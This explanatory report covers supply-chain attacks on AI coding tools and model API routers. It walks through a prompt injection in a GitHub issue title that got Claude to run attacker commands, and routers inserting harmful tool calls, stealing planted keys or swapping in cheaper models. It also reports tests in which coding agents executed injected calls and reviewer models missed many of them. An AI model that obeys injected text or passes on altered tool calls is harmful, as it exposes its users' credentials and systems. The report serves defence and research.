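The security researcher Adnan Khan had already found a way to steal Cline's publishing credentials. Cline used an AI model, Claude, to respond first to GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. Claude had permission to run commands, and Khan found that text in an issue's title could get it to run an attacker's commands.

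The bot could not publish releases itself, but its job shared a build cache (stored files that later jobs reuse) with the job that published Cline's nightly version. An attacker could use the bot to plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and copy that job's credentials. Those credentials gave the same access as the ones for ordinary releases. A change on 21 December 2025, eight weeks before the malicious release, introduced the weakness.

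Khan's route is a plausible explanation for the Cline release, but neither he nor Cline's quoted advisory establishes that the intruder used it. The Hacker News writes that "this is exactly what happened", but the evidence in its article shows only that the intruder had a working publishing token. Khan showed one way to get such a token. LiteLLM lost its token in a different way, to a compromised scanner. According to the article, nobody knows who was behind the Cline release.

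### How a build job signs a package

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for what a build record should contain and how well the build service should protect it. Sigstore is a free public service for signing software without long-lived keys. npm provenance uses both for npm packages. Trusted publishing lets a build job upload a package without a stored token.

Suppose Postmark published its email server on npm with trusted publishing. A release would go roughly as follows:

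1. Postmark registers a GitHub repository and a workflow file with npm as the only place the package may be published from.
2. When Postmark starts a release, GitHub gives the build job an identity token. This is a short-lived statement, signed by GitHub, that names the repository, the workflow and the commit.
3. The job shows the token to npm, which compares it with the registration and grants permission to upload for a short time.
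4. The job computes the hash of the finished package and writes a statement in SLSA's format that ties this hash to the repository, commit and workflow.
5. The job creates a new pair of keys and shows its identity token to Sigstore. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow. The job signs the statement and discards the private key.
6. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit, and npm stores the record with the package.

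The signer is therefore the build job, and GitHub confirms the job's identity. No Postmark employee signs anything, and nobody at Postmark, GitHub or Sigstore certifies that the code is safe. If Postmark has switched off publishing with ordinary tokens, it also has no long-lived token for a thief to steal. As Plate points out about Cline, adding trusted publishing doesn't remove that risk if the project still accepts ordinary tokens.

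### What the consumer has to check

A consumer first computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the hash in the record. The consumer then verifies the signature, its certificate and the entry in the public log. Software can do all of this without any prior information about the package.

The consumer must also know which repository and workflow to expect, because an attacker can build a package in their own repository and get a valid record for it. If phanpak, the developer of postmark-mcp, had done this, the signature would have verified, but the record would have listed phanpak's repository instead of Postmark's. Anyone who saw a green tick next to the package and didn't check the repository name would have missed the difference.

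A missing record can also be a sign of compromise. An intruder who has only a publishing token can upload a file from any computer, but can't get GitHub to confirm that the file came from the project's workflow. If the previous twenty releases had records and the newest has none, either the publisher changed the release process or someone else published the release.

### A missing record at Cline

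Plate advised package users to watch for the "sudden absence" of attestations, which implies that earlier Cline releases had them. Cline said it updated its publishing to support GitHub's identity tokens only after the attack. Both can be true, because npm lets a build job attach a provenance attestation while uploading with an ordinary token. Users could have noticed at once that 2.3.0 lacked an attestation, but this would have been a warning sign only if earlier versions had them.

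npm's usual check would have come too late. The command "npm audit signatures" examines packages that are already installed, and Cline's harmful step ran during installation. The command also reports how many packages have valid records but doesn't raise an alarm when a package has lost one. It checks npm's own signature too, which npm puts on every package it accepts, including those uploaded with stolen tokens. A user would have had to install Cline with scripts switched off, compare its record with those of earlier versions, and only then let the scripts run.

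An installer can do this comparison itself. In late 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, introduced an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker publishing evidence than earlier releases of the same package. With the setting on, pnpm would have blocked Cline 2.3.0 before its script ran, again assuming earlier versions had records.

A rule that blocks releases without a valid build record will sometimes block honest ones, such as when the build service is down and a maintainer uploads an urgent fix by hand. Suppose, using invented rates, that this happens in 1 release out of 50 and that 1 release in 1,000 is malicious. Suppose also that half of the malicious releases come from stolen tokens and have no record, while the other half come through the project's own pipeline and have a valid one.

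- With no record, the chance that a release is malicious is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.999 × 0.02), or about 2.4%.
- With a valid record, it is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.999 × 0.98), or about 0.05%.

Before the check, the chance that a release was compromised was 0.1%. A missing build record makes that about 24 times as likely, while a valid one only halves the chance. More than 97% of releases with missing records are still false alarms, so a sensible response is to wait a day or ask the maintainers. Waiting would have inconvenienced Cline's users very little.

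### The altered Claude Code extension

The second incident involved Anthropic's editor extension for its coding agent, Claude Code. The extension runs in Microsoft's VS Code and in Cursor, an editor built on VS Code's open-source code. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served an altered copy of the extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

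The harmful code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, and the rest of the extension looked normal. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the code sent the attacker details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets. It also tried to set up remote login for the attacker, which failed on most Mac and Windows machines because it needed administrator rights. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) notes that the malware still planted the attacker's login key and its own startup scripts. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the scripts.

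Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports this maximum as a count of about 5,000 installations.

Cursor had itself been harmed by a supplier. It published a detailed report on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises the attack. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent. Some of the records contained unredacted credentials, which gave access to Cursor's internal tools. The attacker then used a stolen internal credential to change the extension.

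TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the session records came from fewer than 0.05% of users and that the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers. These percentages are a poor measure of the danger, since the attacker needed only one credential that could publish to the marketplace. TecnoAndroid adds that the security company Wiz counts the incident among a series of attacks on AI developer platforms, which Wiz calls Black October. The attackers mainly wanted to steal credentials for AI models. At the hosting company Railway, stolen secrets led to about €640,000 in fraudulent charges.

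### Whether Open VSX also carried it

The macOS security firm Phorion said it had found the malicious version on Open VSX, an open marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. If that were right, the attack would have reached well beyond Cursor. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) lists Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity among other products that use the registry. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed Phorion's claim a day after the attack.

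The evidence favours Sharma. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker put the altered copies directly in the cache that serves its marketplace. TecnoAndroid, drawing on the same account, reports that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's genuine extension was compromised. Cursor could examine the cache, and it had no obvious reason to blame its own systems if the fault lay with Open VSX.

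Statements from the other companies are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Anthropic said that attackers had not compromised its systems or its employees' laptops. Mynavi News reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm, but that finding does not cover Open VSX. The Eclipse Foundation's announcement dates from March, so it is evidence only of how the registry normally works. Open VSX's upload records for 29 October would be the best remaining check.

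Phorion's mistake, if it was one, is understandable. Open VSX became the default library for Cursor's marketplace in mid-2025, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, so someone who downloaded the file through Cursor could reasonably have assumed it came from Open VSX.

### Where the check has to happen

In March the Eclipse Foundation announced that Open VSX had begun checking extensions before publishing them. It looks for imitated names, exposed passwords and known malicious patterns, and holds suspicious uploads for review. These checks suit cases like the one SC Media describes, in which a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a lookalike extension in Cursor. They could not have helped with the Claude Code extension, because the attacker changed the file later, in Cursor's cache.

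A check on the user's machine would have worked much better. If Anthropic had signed a record for every version of its extension, and Cursor's editor had required a matching record before installing one, the editor would have refused the altered file, even though it came from the right marketplace under the right name. The file's hash would have differed from the one in the genuine version's record, or, if Anthropic had never released a version with that number, there would have been no record to match.

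The editor would have needed a separate source for the rule that this extension must have a record from Anthropic. If it had fetched the rule from the same cache as the file, the attacker could have changed both. A plain hash displayed next to a download has the same weakness.

Sharma argues that checking the publisher's name doesn't help "when the publisher is real", and recommends watching what an extension does once it runs. He is right about names, but a signature check is stronger because the attacker could use Anthropic's name but could not sign as its build job. Monitoring is still useful because it can catch a harmful extension that did come from the publisher's build.

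### True records of harmful releases

Some harmful releases come from the publisher's own build and have valid records. The attacker in Khan's scenario could have left the credentials alone and let the nightly job publish altered code from the poisoned cache. Any record for that release would have correctly listed Cline's repository, its workflow and a harmless commit. The same weakness could therefore have produced a release with no record or one with a valid record, depending on what the attacker did next.

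This had already happened to Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for image recognition. In December 2024 attackers poisoned its build cache, and the project's own pipeline published two versions that contained a cryptocurrency miner. According to PyPI's analysis, both had valid attestations. A few days later the attackers used an old token to upload two more malicious versions, which had no attestations.

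SLSA addresses poisoned caches at its third level. The first level requires only that a build record exist, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third requires that separate builds cannot influence one another, which explicitly rules out planting files in another build's cache. It also requires that the project's own build steps cannot reach the signing key. An ordinary npm record falls short of the third level because it is signed in the same job that runs the project's code, so malicious code in that job can also request a signature.

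Even a build at the third level compiles whatever source code it receives. It also would not have stopped LiteLLM's second compromise, because the attacker approved that release with an engineer's stolen token. A build record can show that the approved workflow ran, but not who used the token to approve it.

| Release | How the attacker got it out | What a check of the build record would have shown |
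|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Published it from an account of their own | No record, or a valid one that named the wrong repository |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Uploaded them with a stolen PyPI token | No record from LiteLLM's build job |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Uploaded it with a stolen npm token | No record, suspicious only if earlier versions had one |
| Claude Code extension 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | Wrote them into Cursor's cache | No match with any record from Anthropic, if Anthropic published them |
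| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Took over the release pipeline | A valid record, if the pipeline made one |

### The same name, a different repository

Until October 2026, the first step of trusted publishing, registering a repository with npm, had a weakness. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm recognised a repository by its name instead of its permanent identification number. In research called SlugFest, they identified more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have exploited without stealing any credentials. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026).

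A GitHub account name does not reliably identify a developer, because someone else may be able to register the name after the developer renames or deletes the account. The new owner could then create a repository with the same address as the old one, and GitHub would correctly confirm that a build job came from that address. If npm checked only that the address matched the one it had on record, it would accept the new owner's package.

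The resulting build record would also have named the expected repository, so a consumer who followed the usual advice and checked the name would have found nothing wrong. Sigstore's certificates include the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner. A consumer could have noticed the change by comparing these numbers with those in an earlier release, but few people would think to check them.

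The 1,500 packages together had more than 10 million downloads, an average of under 7,000 each. Most were therefore probably small, though a few popular ones could account for much of the total. Adebayo reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. The article does not claim that the package was malicious, so this is evidence that agents use such packages, but not that anyone exploited the flaw.

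### Who publishes records and who checks them

Build records are optional on npm and PyPI. npm introduced them in 2023, so a package whose last release is older than that cannot have one. A firm that refused every package without a record would have to give up much ordinary software. pnpm's rule is more practical because it rejects a package only when the evidence for it gets weaker. The rule does not protect packages that never had records, or someone who installs a new malicious package for the first time.

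Agents make checking by hand even less realistic. Adebayo, citing Bloom's data, reports that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's. The article also gives a figure of two to three direct installations a day for developers' machines. This is probably per agent, since it comes to only 60 to 90 a month (five agents at that rate would install 300 to 450). Bloom's numbers warrant some caution because the company sells protection against unwanted installations.

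If one legitimate release in 50 lacked a build record, which is an invented rate, 350 installations a month would still produce seven false alarms a month on each developer's machine, assuming all the packages normally had records. These numbers exclude dependencies. A firm would need software to handle most alarms, for example by holding a release for a day and installing it if nobody has reported a problem by then. The launchers in the Corelight test make such a delay harder because they fetch and run a package in one step.

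A server's build record doesn't cover anything a launcher adds later, so each dependency of Corelight's server would have needed its own record and check. Hosted connectors need a different kind of attestation, one that proves what is running on someone else's machine.

### Signed model files

A developer who runs a language model on their own machines downloads its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually as a folder of large files. An attacker who swaps one of these files can change what the model does for everyone who downloads it. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so that anyone who downloads the model can detect a changed, missing or added file. The signer can use Sigstore or their own key.

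A signature on a model's weight files shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them. It doesn't show what data went into training or whether the model behaves well. With a software package, a reviewer can compare the code with the source named in the build record. Model weights have no readable source, and repeating the training to check them would be extremely expensive for a large model and might not reproduce them exactly. If someone planted a hidden behaviour during training, the developer's signature on the finished files would still be valid.

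## Model API routers: who can alter an answer on its way back

Signatures on packages and model weights help people who download files, but most applications never download a model. They send each request to a provider's data centre, often through a router, and the answer is new every time, so nobody can publish its hash in advance. Some developers use a router because the provider doesn't sell directly in their region. OpenRouter, a major router, carries more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

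A dishonest router can do harm just by changing an answer before passing it on.

### Two encrypted connections

TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, protects the connection between two endpoints and lets one check the other's identity. When a developer enters a router's address in an assistant's settings, the router becomes the endpoint. TLS then confirms that the assistant has reached that router and keeps everyone else out of the connection. But the router must decrypt each message before forwarding it, so TLS doesn't stop the router from reading or altering it.

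An eavesdropper on a public network would have to break or bypass the encryption to alter an answer. The router's operator doesn't have to, because the customer chose to connect the assistant to the router's address. Stricter checks of the router's certificate don't protect against the operator, since they only make it more certain that the assistant has reached the right router.

A request may also pass through several routers in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends the request to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller. An honest reseller can therefore deliver an altered answer without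 knowing it.

### One changed argument

Suppose the accounts office's assistant has fetched the three overdue invoices and is about to write the reminder.

1. The assistant sends the router the conversation so far, including the invoices and the firm's bank account number. The router forwards it to the provider.
2. The model returns a harmless call to the email tool, with the customer's address, a subject line, and a text that contains the correct account number.
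3. The router replaces the account number in the text with another of the same length and leaves everything else alone.
4. The assistant receives a valid tool call and runs it. It never had the model's version, so it has nothing to compare the call with.
5. The email tool confirms that it has sent the message. The assistant returns this confirmation to the model, along with a copy of the conversation that includes the altered call. The router can put the original number back in that copy, so the model sees exactly what it wrote.
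6. The model tells the user that the reminder has gone out.

Afterwards, the assistant's log has the wrong account number and the provider's log has the right one, but nobody routinely compares the two. The firm could still have caught this particular change, because the invoices came straight from the connector to the assistant, giving it a copy of the account number that had not passed through the router. A few lines of code could have compared that copy with the number in the email before the email was sent.

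A coding agent often has no trusted copy of a command or package name to compare with the answer, because the model chooses both. A router can change the address in a download command, or replace a package name in an install command with a lookalike published by the attacker. The lookalike comes from the usual registry, so a rule that checks only web addresses won't block it. A router can also copy any password or key in the traffic without changing anything, so inspecting the answers won't reveal the theft.

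### Nine routers out of 428

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that do these things. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, who worked from the full paper, describes the test. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran an agent through it on realistic jobs, such as installing packages and handling files. They ran every returned tool call in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. A second agent reviewed the suspicious cases.

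They also let planted credentials pass through the routers: Amazon cloud keys that reported any later use, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put an attacker's command or package into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
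| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The table includes only 28 paid routers, too few to show whether they are safer than free ones, although they look safer here. If planted keys were misused at the same rate on paid and free routers (17 in 400), a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time. For altered tool calls, 1 in 28 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%, and that range assumes a random sample, which this was not.

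The counts of harmful routers are minimums. The 17 would not include a router whose operator copied a key and saved it for later, or recognised it as bait. Routers that alter tool calls could also be missed, because some attack selectively. One of the two that did so waited until it had handled 50 requests, so a developer who tried it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other attacked only sessions that ran commands without asking the user, in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. The tests detected these attacks only because they happened to meet the conditions.

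### Honest routers with dishonest company

Liu and colleagues also tested how an ordinary router might come under an attacker's control. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in online groups where router operators trade access. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text), and the researchers could see traffic from more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

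The researchers then set up poorly protected routers as decoys, on 20 web domains and 20 other network addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Other services later began sending their own customers' traffic through them. The decoys carried about 2 billion tokens, 99 different credentials in readable form, and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The people behind those sessions had presumably never heard of the decoys. Criminals running the same routers could have changed the commands in every session.

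In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), Codex was running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker at the relay would rarely have needed a clever trigger to get past a human. The sample consists of people whose traffic had reached a badly secured relay, so this percentage may not hold for all Codex users.

### What coding agents did with altered answers

An agent might not run a harmful tool call it receives from a router. Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and found that four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code, received the altered calls in a valid format nearly every time. They didn't measure how many of those calls the programs would have executed.

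*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tests how coding agents respond when a router inserts harmful tool calls into a model's answers, using a router that the researchers built. They wrote 400 harmful calls, 100 each for running malicious code, writing faulty code, leaking private data and planting bad dependencies. They gave Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode three real bug reports to fix. They recorded the provider's answers during a normal run, then replayed the recording with one harmful call inserted at a random point, so that any difference came from the insertion and not from the model's natural variation. Testing each of the 400 calls on all three tasks gave 1,200 runs per configuration.

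The router inserted the calls in four ways, from crude to subtle. It replaced the model's whole answer, added a call to it, added a call and rewrote the explanation to match, or had a model generate a new answer that included the call from the start. None of the four agents blocked any of the harmful calls.

Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because the main test used settings that approve everything automatically, so nothing could block the calls. The results for the more cautious settings are more informative. Claude Code's plan mode instructs the model only to read files and propose changes, but that instruction can't block a call that the router adds after the model has answered. Some agents can also ask a model to review risky actions. In this test, the review requests went through the same router, which could have tampered with them too.

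The researchers left out Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves each action, because they were studying automated behaviour. A careful person might well have stopped a command unrelated to the bug, though perhaps less often when the router had rewritten the explanation to justify it.

Checking whether the agent finishes its work is a weak safeguard. When the router interfered, the success rate on the bug reports fell by less than one percentage point with Claude Code and two DeepSeek models, and by about seven points with Kimi and Qwen models. A developer who got a working fix would have had little reason to suspect that something else had also run.

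### Rules and reviewers on the customer's side

Both research teams tested a rule that allows commands to use only approved web addresses and packages. In Liu and colleagues' test, it blocked every harmful sample and only 1% of harmless commands. In the other team's test, the rule, applied to Claude Code, blocked between 31% and 44% of the four coding agents' harmful calls.

The choice of samples probably explains most of this. The first team tested the rule on commands that download or install something, which are the commands it checks. In the second team's collection, 123 of the 400 calls wrote or edited a file instead, and a list of approved addresses can't detect a subtle bug in a program. The rule is also easy to evade even for the commands it checks. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about the rule and hosted the harmful file at an approved address, it blocked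 nothing.

A separate model did somewhat better as a reviewer if it had its own direct connection to its provider. The best reviewer blocked 64% of harmful calls when the insertions were crudest, but no reviewer blocked more than 52% for any of the three subtler kinds. False alarms varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 74 harmless calls along with 745 harmful ones in the crudest condition, while Kimi-2.7 Code blocked more harmless calls than harmful ones in two of the four conditions. Direct edits to existing files did not trigger a review, so the reviewers never saw them.

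These percentages depend on three bug reports and a hand-made set of attacks, so a reviewer at a particular company could perform differently. The results still suggest that a reviewer should not share a router with the agent it reviews.

### A different model under the same name

A router can also cheat its customers by sending their requests to a cheaper model than the one they pay for. This can cause harm when the customer is running an agent, because a weaker model may misread an invoice or choose the wrong tool.

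*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) looked for such substitutions by matching fingerprints, or characteristic patterns in a model's answers, against profiles of known models. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but the answers matched GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. It also sold Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the answers resembled those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and customers paid about seven times that model's price. In a third case, customers paid 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini and got answers that matched a Qwen model. Avoiding suspiciously cheap offers would not have protected customers from these services.

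Fingerprints can match only models that the researchers have profiled, and other researchers have trained weaker models to imitate the fingerprints of stronger ones. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) instead checks routers' answers, memory of earlier turns, bills and response times through their public interfaces. It reports visible discrepancies without trying to infer what happens inside the routers.

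### Comparing a router's answers with official ones

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays, their term for routers, for *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). The relays offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten were cheaper than the official service, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers asked each relay and the official service the same questions and counted the correct answers.

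Easy questions would be useless because almost any model would get them right, so the researchers wrote 96 candidate questions and tried them on the two official models and three cheaper ones. For each official model, they kept 25 questions that it usually got right and at least two of the cheaper models usually got wrong. Some were about recent events, and others were hard reasoning tasks. Each relay answered every question five times, for up to 125 answers per model.

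One cheap relay offering Claude Opus 5 answered 88 of 125 questions correctly, while the official service answered 124. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues flagged a relay when the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They called the difference "confirmed" if it also exceeded 20 percentage points, and "suspected" if it was smaller or less certain. The "confirmed" label therefore refers only to a large difference in accuracy.

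To find out what the test could detect, the researchers mixed stored official answers with answers from the cheaper models. The test always raised a flag when a quarter of the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-4.5-Flash. When GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra, the test raised a flag in only 4% of simulations. The rate rose to 78% when Luna supplied half of the answers and 100% when it supplied all of them. Luna has a later knowledge cutoff than Astra, so the questions about recent events could not separate them. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same cheaper models' answers.

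A router that sends a quarter of its traffic to a cheaper, closely related model would therefore usually pass. The customer would occasionally get a worse answer but would see no pattern.

### Seven cheap relays and two others

In the first round, 7 of the 10 cheap relays were flagged for at least one model, compared with 2 of the other 10. If price made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven in about 7% of samples (p = 0.07). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so this is only weak evidence that cheap relays are worse, and the sample is too small to establish it.

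Counting only relays that stayed flagged under four scoring rules gives 7 against 1 (p = 0.02). Wu and colleagues warn against preferring this figure because they added the stricter count after the first was not significant at the 5% level. They also enlarged their sample after seeing preliminary results for cheap relays.

The calculation for each relay also treats the 125 answers as independent, but they come from 25 questions asked five times each, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question will often get it wrong all five times. The evidence is therefore weaker than the calculation implies. This hardly matters for the largest gaps, but it can change the conclusion about small ones.

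### Why seven results changed on retesting

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, with new official answers. They could retest 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. The test flagged nine both times, 19 neither time, five only the first time and two only the second.

Three of the five lost flags were based on gaps of less than nine percentage points. For example, one relay got 117 of 125 answers right under the name GPT-6 Astra, while the official service got 124 that day. The official service got only 119 in a collection two days later. The relay would have been two answers behind that score and would not have been flagged.

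The same relay shows that the correction for multiple comparisons can change a result. If researchers test many relays, some will look bad by chance, so they require stronger evidence before flagging any one of them. How much stronger depends on which results they group together. Wu and colleagues corrected the first round in several small groups and the second in one large group. When they used one large group for each round, this relay's first-round flag disappeared, and six combinations changed instead of seven.

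The other four changes were larger. Two relays that had trailed the official Astra by 18 and 24 points came within about 1 and 3 points of it. Their operators might have stopped using a cheaper model, removed an instruction, or moved the researchers' account to a different supplier.

A third relay, which charged the official price, went from slightly ahead of Astra to 25 points behind. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. It appears to have sent part of its traffic to an older model. The last relay was flagged because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. With the refusals excluded, there was no detectable difference between the two.

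Nobody knows how often flags would change if a service stayed the same. Measuring that would have required putting the official service through the whole procedure twice as if it were a relay, which the researchers didn't do. A customer should test a router at least twice before cancelling a contract or relying on a good result.

### What can cause a flag besides substitution

A flag shows that a relay's answers were less accurate than the official ones, or occasionally more accurate, but it doesn't identify the model behind them. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, but only 6 when told to refuse a question if it didn't know the answer. That one added sentence changed the same model's accuracy by more than many of the gaps that led to flags.

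Some relays appear to add instructions, judging by their bills. On one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens and three relays counted about 4,420. The relays billed most of the extra tokens at the lower price for text that a provider has recently processed and stored, which is consistent with putting the same long instructions in front of every request. Altogether, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The largest surplus came from a relay that seemed to wrap each request in instructions for a coding program.

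All five relays had accuracy flags in both rounds, so hidden instructions might explain both the extra tokens and the worse answers. But one of the five still reported extra tokens for Astra in the second round, when its Astra answers were nearly as good as the official ones. A relay could also have invented the extra tokens. It supplies both the token counts and the account balances, so a customer cannot tell from the bill whether any extra text existed.

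At six relays the researchers could compare the reported tokens with the change in their account balance, and the two agreed to the cent. Only one of the six was among the five relays with large surpluses, and it charged for the extra tokens. At its prices, the input for the short question cost about 17 times as much as 36 tokens would have, but still less than a tenth of a cent. If the hidden text was real, the extra charge matters less than the fact that the customer's agent was following several pages of instructions the customer had never seen.

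None of this proves bad intent. Some relay operators disclose that they use fallback models or add their own instructions. Others may be passing on answers from an upstream supplier that they can't check either. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the 20 services anonymous and accused none of them of malice.

### No injections, and 30 calls to a disabled tool

Wu and colleagues also searched for the kind of tampering Liu and colleagues found. They asked each relay for code and installation instructions and screened the answers for lookalike packages, dangerous commands and unexpected web addresses. Two of the researchers then read every suspicious case. They confirmed no injection in 3,332 answers over the two rounds.

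If the answers were independent and the screening perfect, this would put the rate of injections in such answers below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. But it would be weak evidence about a selective attacker. The requests were single questions without passwords, and the researchers executed nothing, so a router that altered answers only in auto-approved coding sessions would have left these unchanged. Each relay also supplied only about 50 of these answers per model in each round. A relay that altered one answer in 1,000 would have had roughly a 90% chance of going undetected over 100 answers.

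A request to a model can list tools and also forbid their use. In the first round of the same test, four relays returned a total of 30 calls to a tool that the request had forbidden, 24 of them from one relay. No relay did this in the second round, and the official services never did.

The tool was a dummy that did nothing, and the researchers ran none of the calls. The cause of the calls is unclear. A relay might have dropped the restriction when it converted the request to another format, or the model behind the relay might have ignored the restriction. Either way, an application that has forbidden a tool should itself refuse any call to that tool rather than rely on the router or the model to enforce the ban.

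### Why the rates don't add up to one

These studies measured different things in different places, so they don't give a single figure for how many routers are dishonest.

| Study | What the researchers tested | How they tested it | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 428 routers, mostly free and from Chinese-language sources | Ran an agent with planted credentials and executed its tool calls | Altered tool calls and use of the credentials |
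| *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* | One router they had built to attack | Inserted 400 harmful calls into three tasks | Harmful calls blocked before they ran |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays with English websites that took cards or PayPal | Sent single requests and executed nothing | Accuracy, injections, forbidden calls and billing |

The second study does not measure how many real routers attack, because its router always did. Chance could easily explain the difference between the other two, one of which found nine injecting routers among 428 (2.1%) while Wu and colleagues found none among 20. If 2.1% of the relays Wu and colleagues drew from had also been malicious, a sample of 20 would have contained none about 65% of the time. The chance of finding none would have been higher still, because their simpler test would not have exposed every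 attacker.

The accuracy flags are even less related to the injection counts. A relay can return a cheaper model's answers without ever tampering with a command, or return perfect answers for months while stealing every key that passes through it. A firm choosing a router therefore can't treat a good score on one test as evidence about the other.

### Choosing which requests go through a router

Connecting directly to the provider is the surest protection, at least for agents that run commands without approval or handle valuable keys. Anyone who must use a router can limit the data it receives by keeping passwords out of prompts and files that the agent reads. They can also reduce the harm an altered answer could cause by checking each tool call against fixed rules on their own machine.

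A firm can also run its own router. This removes the outside operator from the connection, but the firm then has to maintain software that holds all its model keys. LiteLLM, the router that attackers backdoored in March 2026, has also had ordinary security flaws. Crosley describes one that let any logged-in user make the router send its providers' keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM fixed it in August 2026.

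Comparing a router's answers with the provider's official ones can reveal tampering, but only after the router has answered, and only on the questions tested. To verify that a particular tool call hasn't been altered, the customer would need a signature from the provider or proof of which code the router is running. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

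## Signed and attested responses: proving where an output came from

A signature from the model's provider would let the accounts office detect a router that changed the account number in a tool call. Email already uses such signatures under a standard called DKIM. The sender's mail system signs a message, and the recipient's system can check the signature no matter how many relays handled the message. Researchers have proposed three ways to give model answers similar protection. The provider can sign each answer, the router can run in an enclave that its operator can't look into, or someone with a copy of the model can recompute the answer.

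### What the signature has to cover

A router can't edit a signed answer without invalidating the signature, but it could return a genuine answer to a different question. The signature therefore has to tie the answer to other facts about the exchange, such as the question.

| What the router does | What the signature must include | Why the trick works otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the account number in the model's tool call | A hash of the answer | Nothing ties the signature to the original text |
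| Changes an invoice on its way to the model | A hash of the request | The model copies the wrong number and the provider signs the result |
| Returns last month's answer to an identical request | A one-time number chosen by the customer | Both requests have the same hash |
| Holds an answer back and delivers it a day later | The time of issue and an expiry time | The one-time number is still unused |
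| Sends the request to a cheaper model | The model's name | The answer is genuine but comes from the wrong model |

The altered invoice is the easiest of these to overlook. The assistant gets the invoices directly from the connector but sends them to the model through the router. If the router changes the account number, the model will put the wrong number in the reminder, and the provider's signature on that tool call will still be valid. The firm can detect the change only by hashing the request as it left its own machine and comparing the result with the hash in the signature.

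### Signing only the tool call

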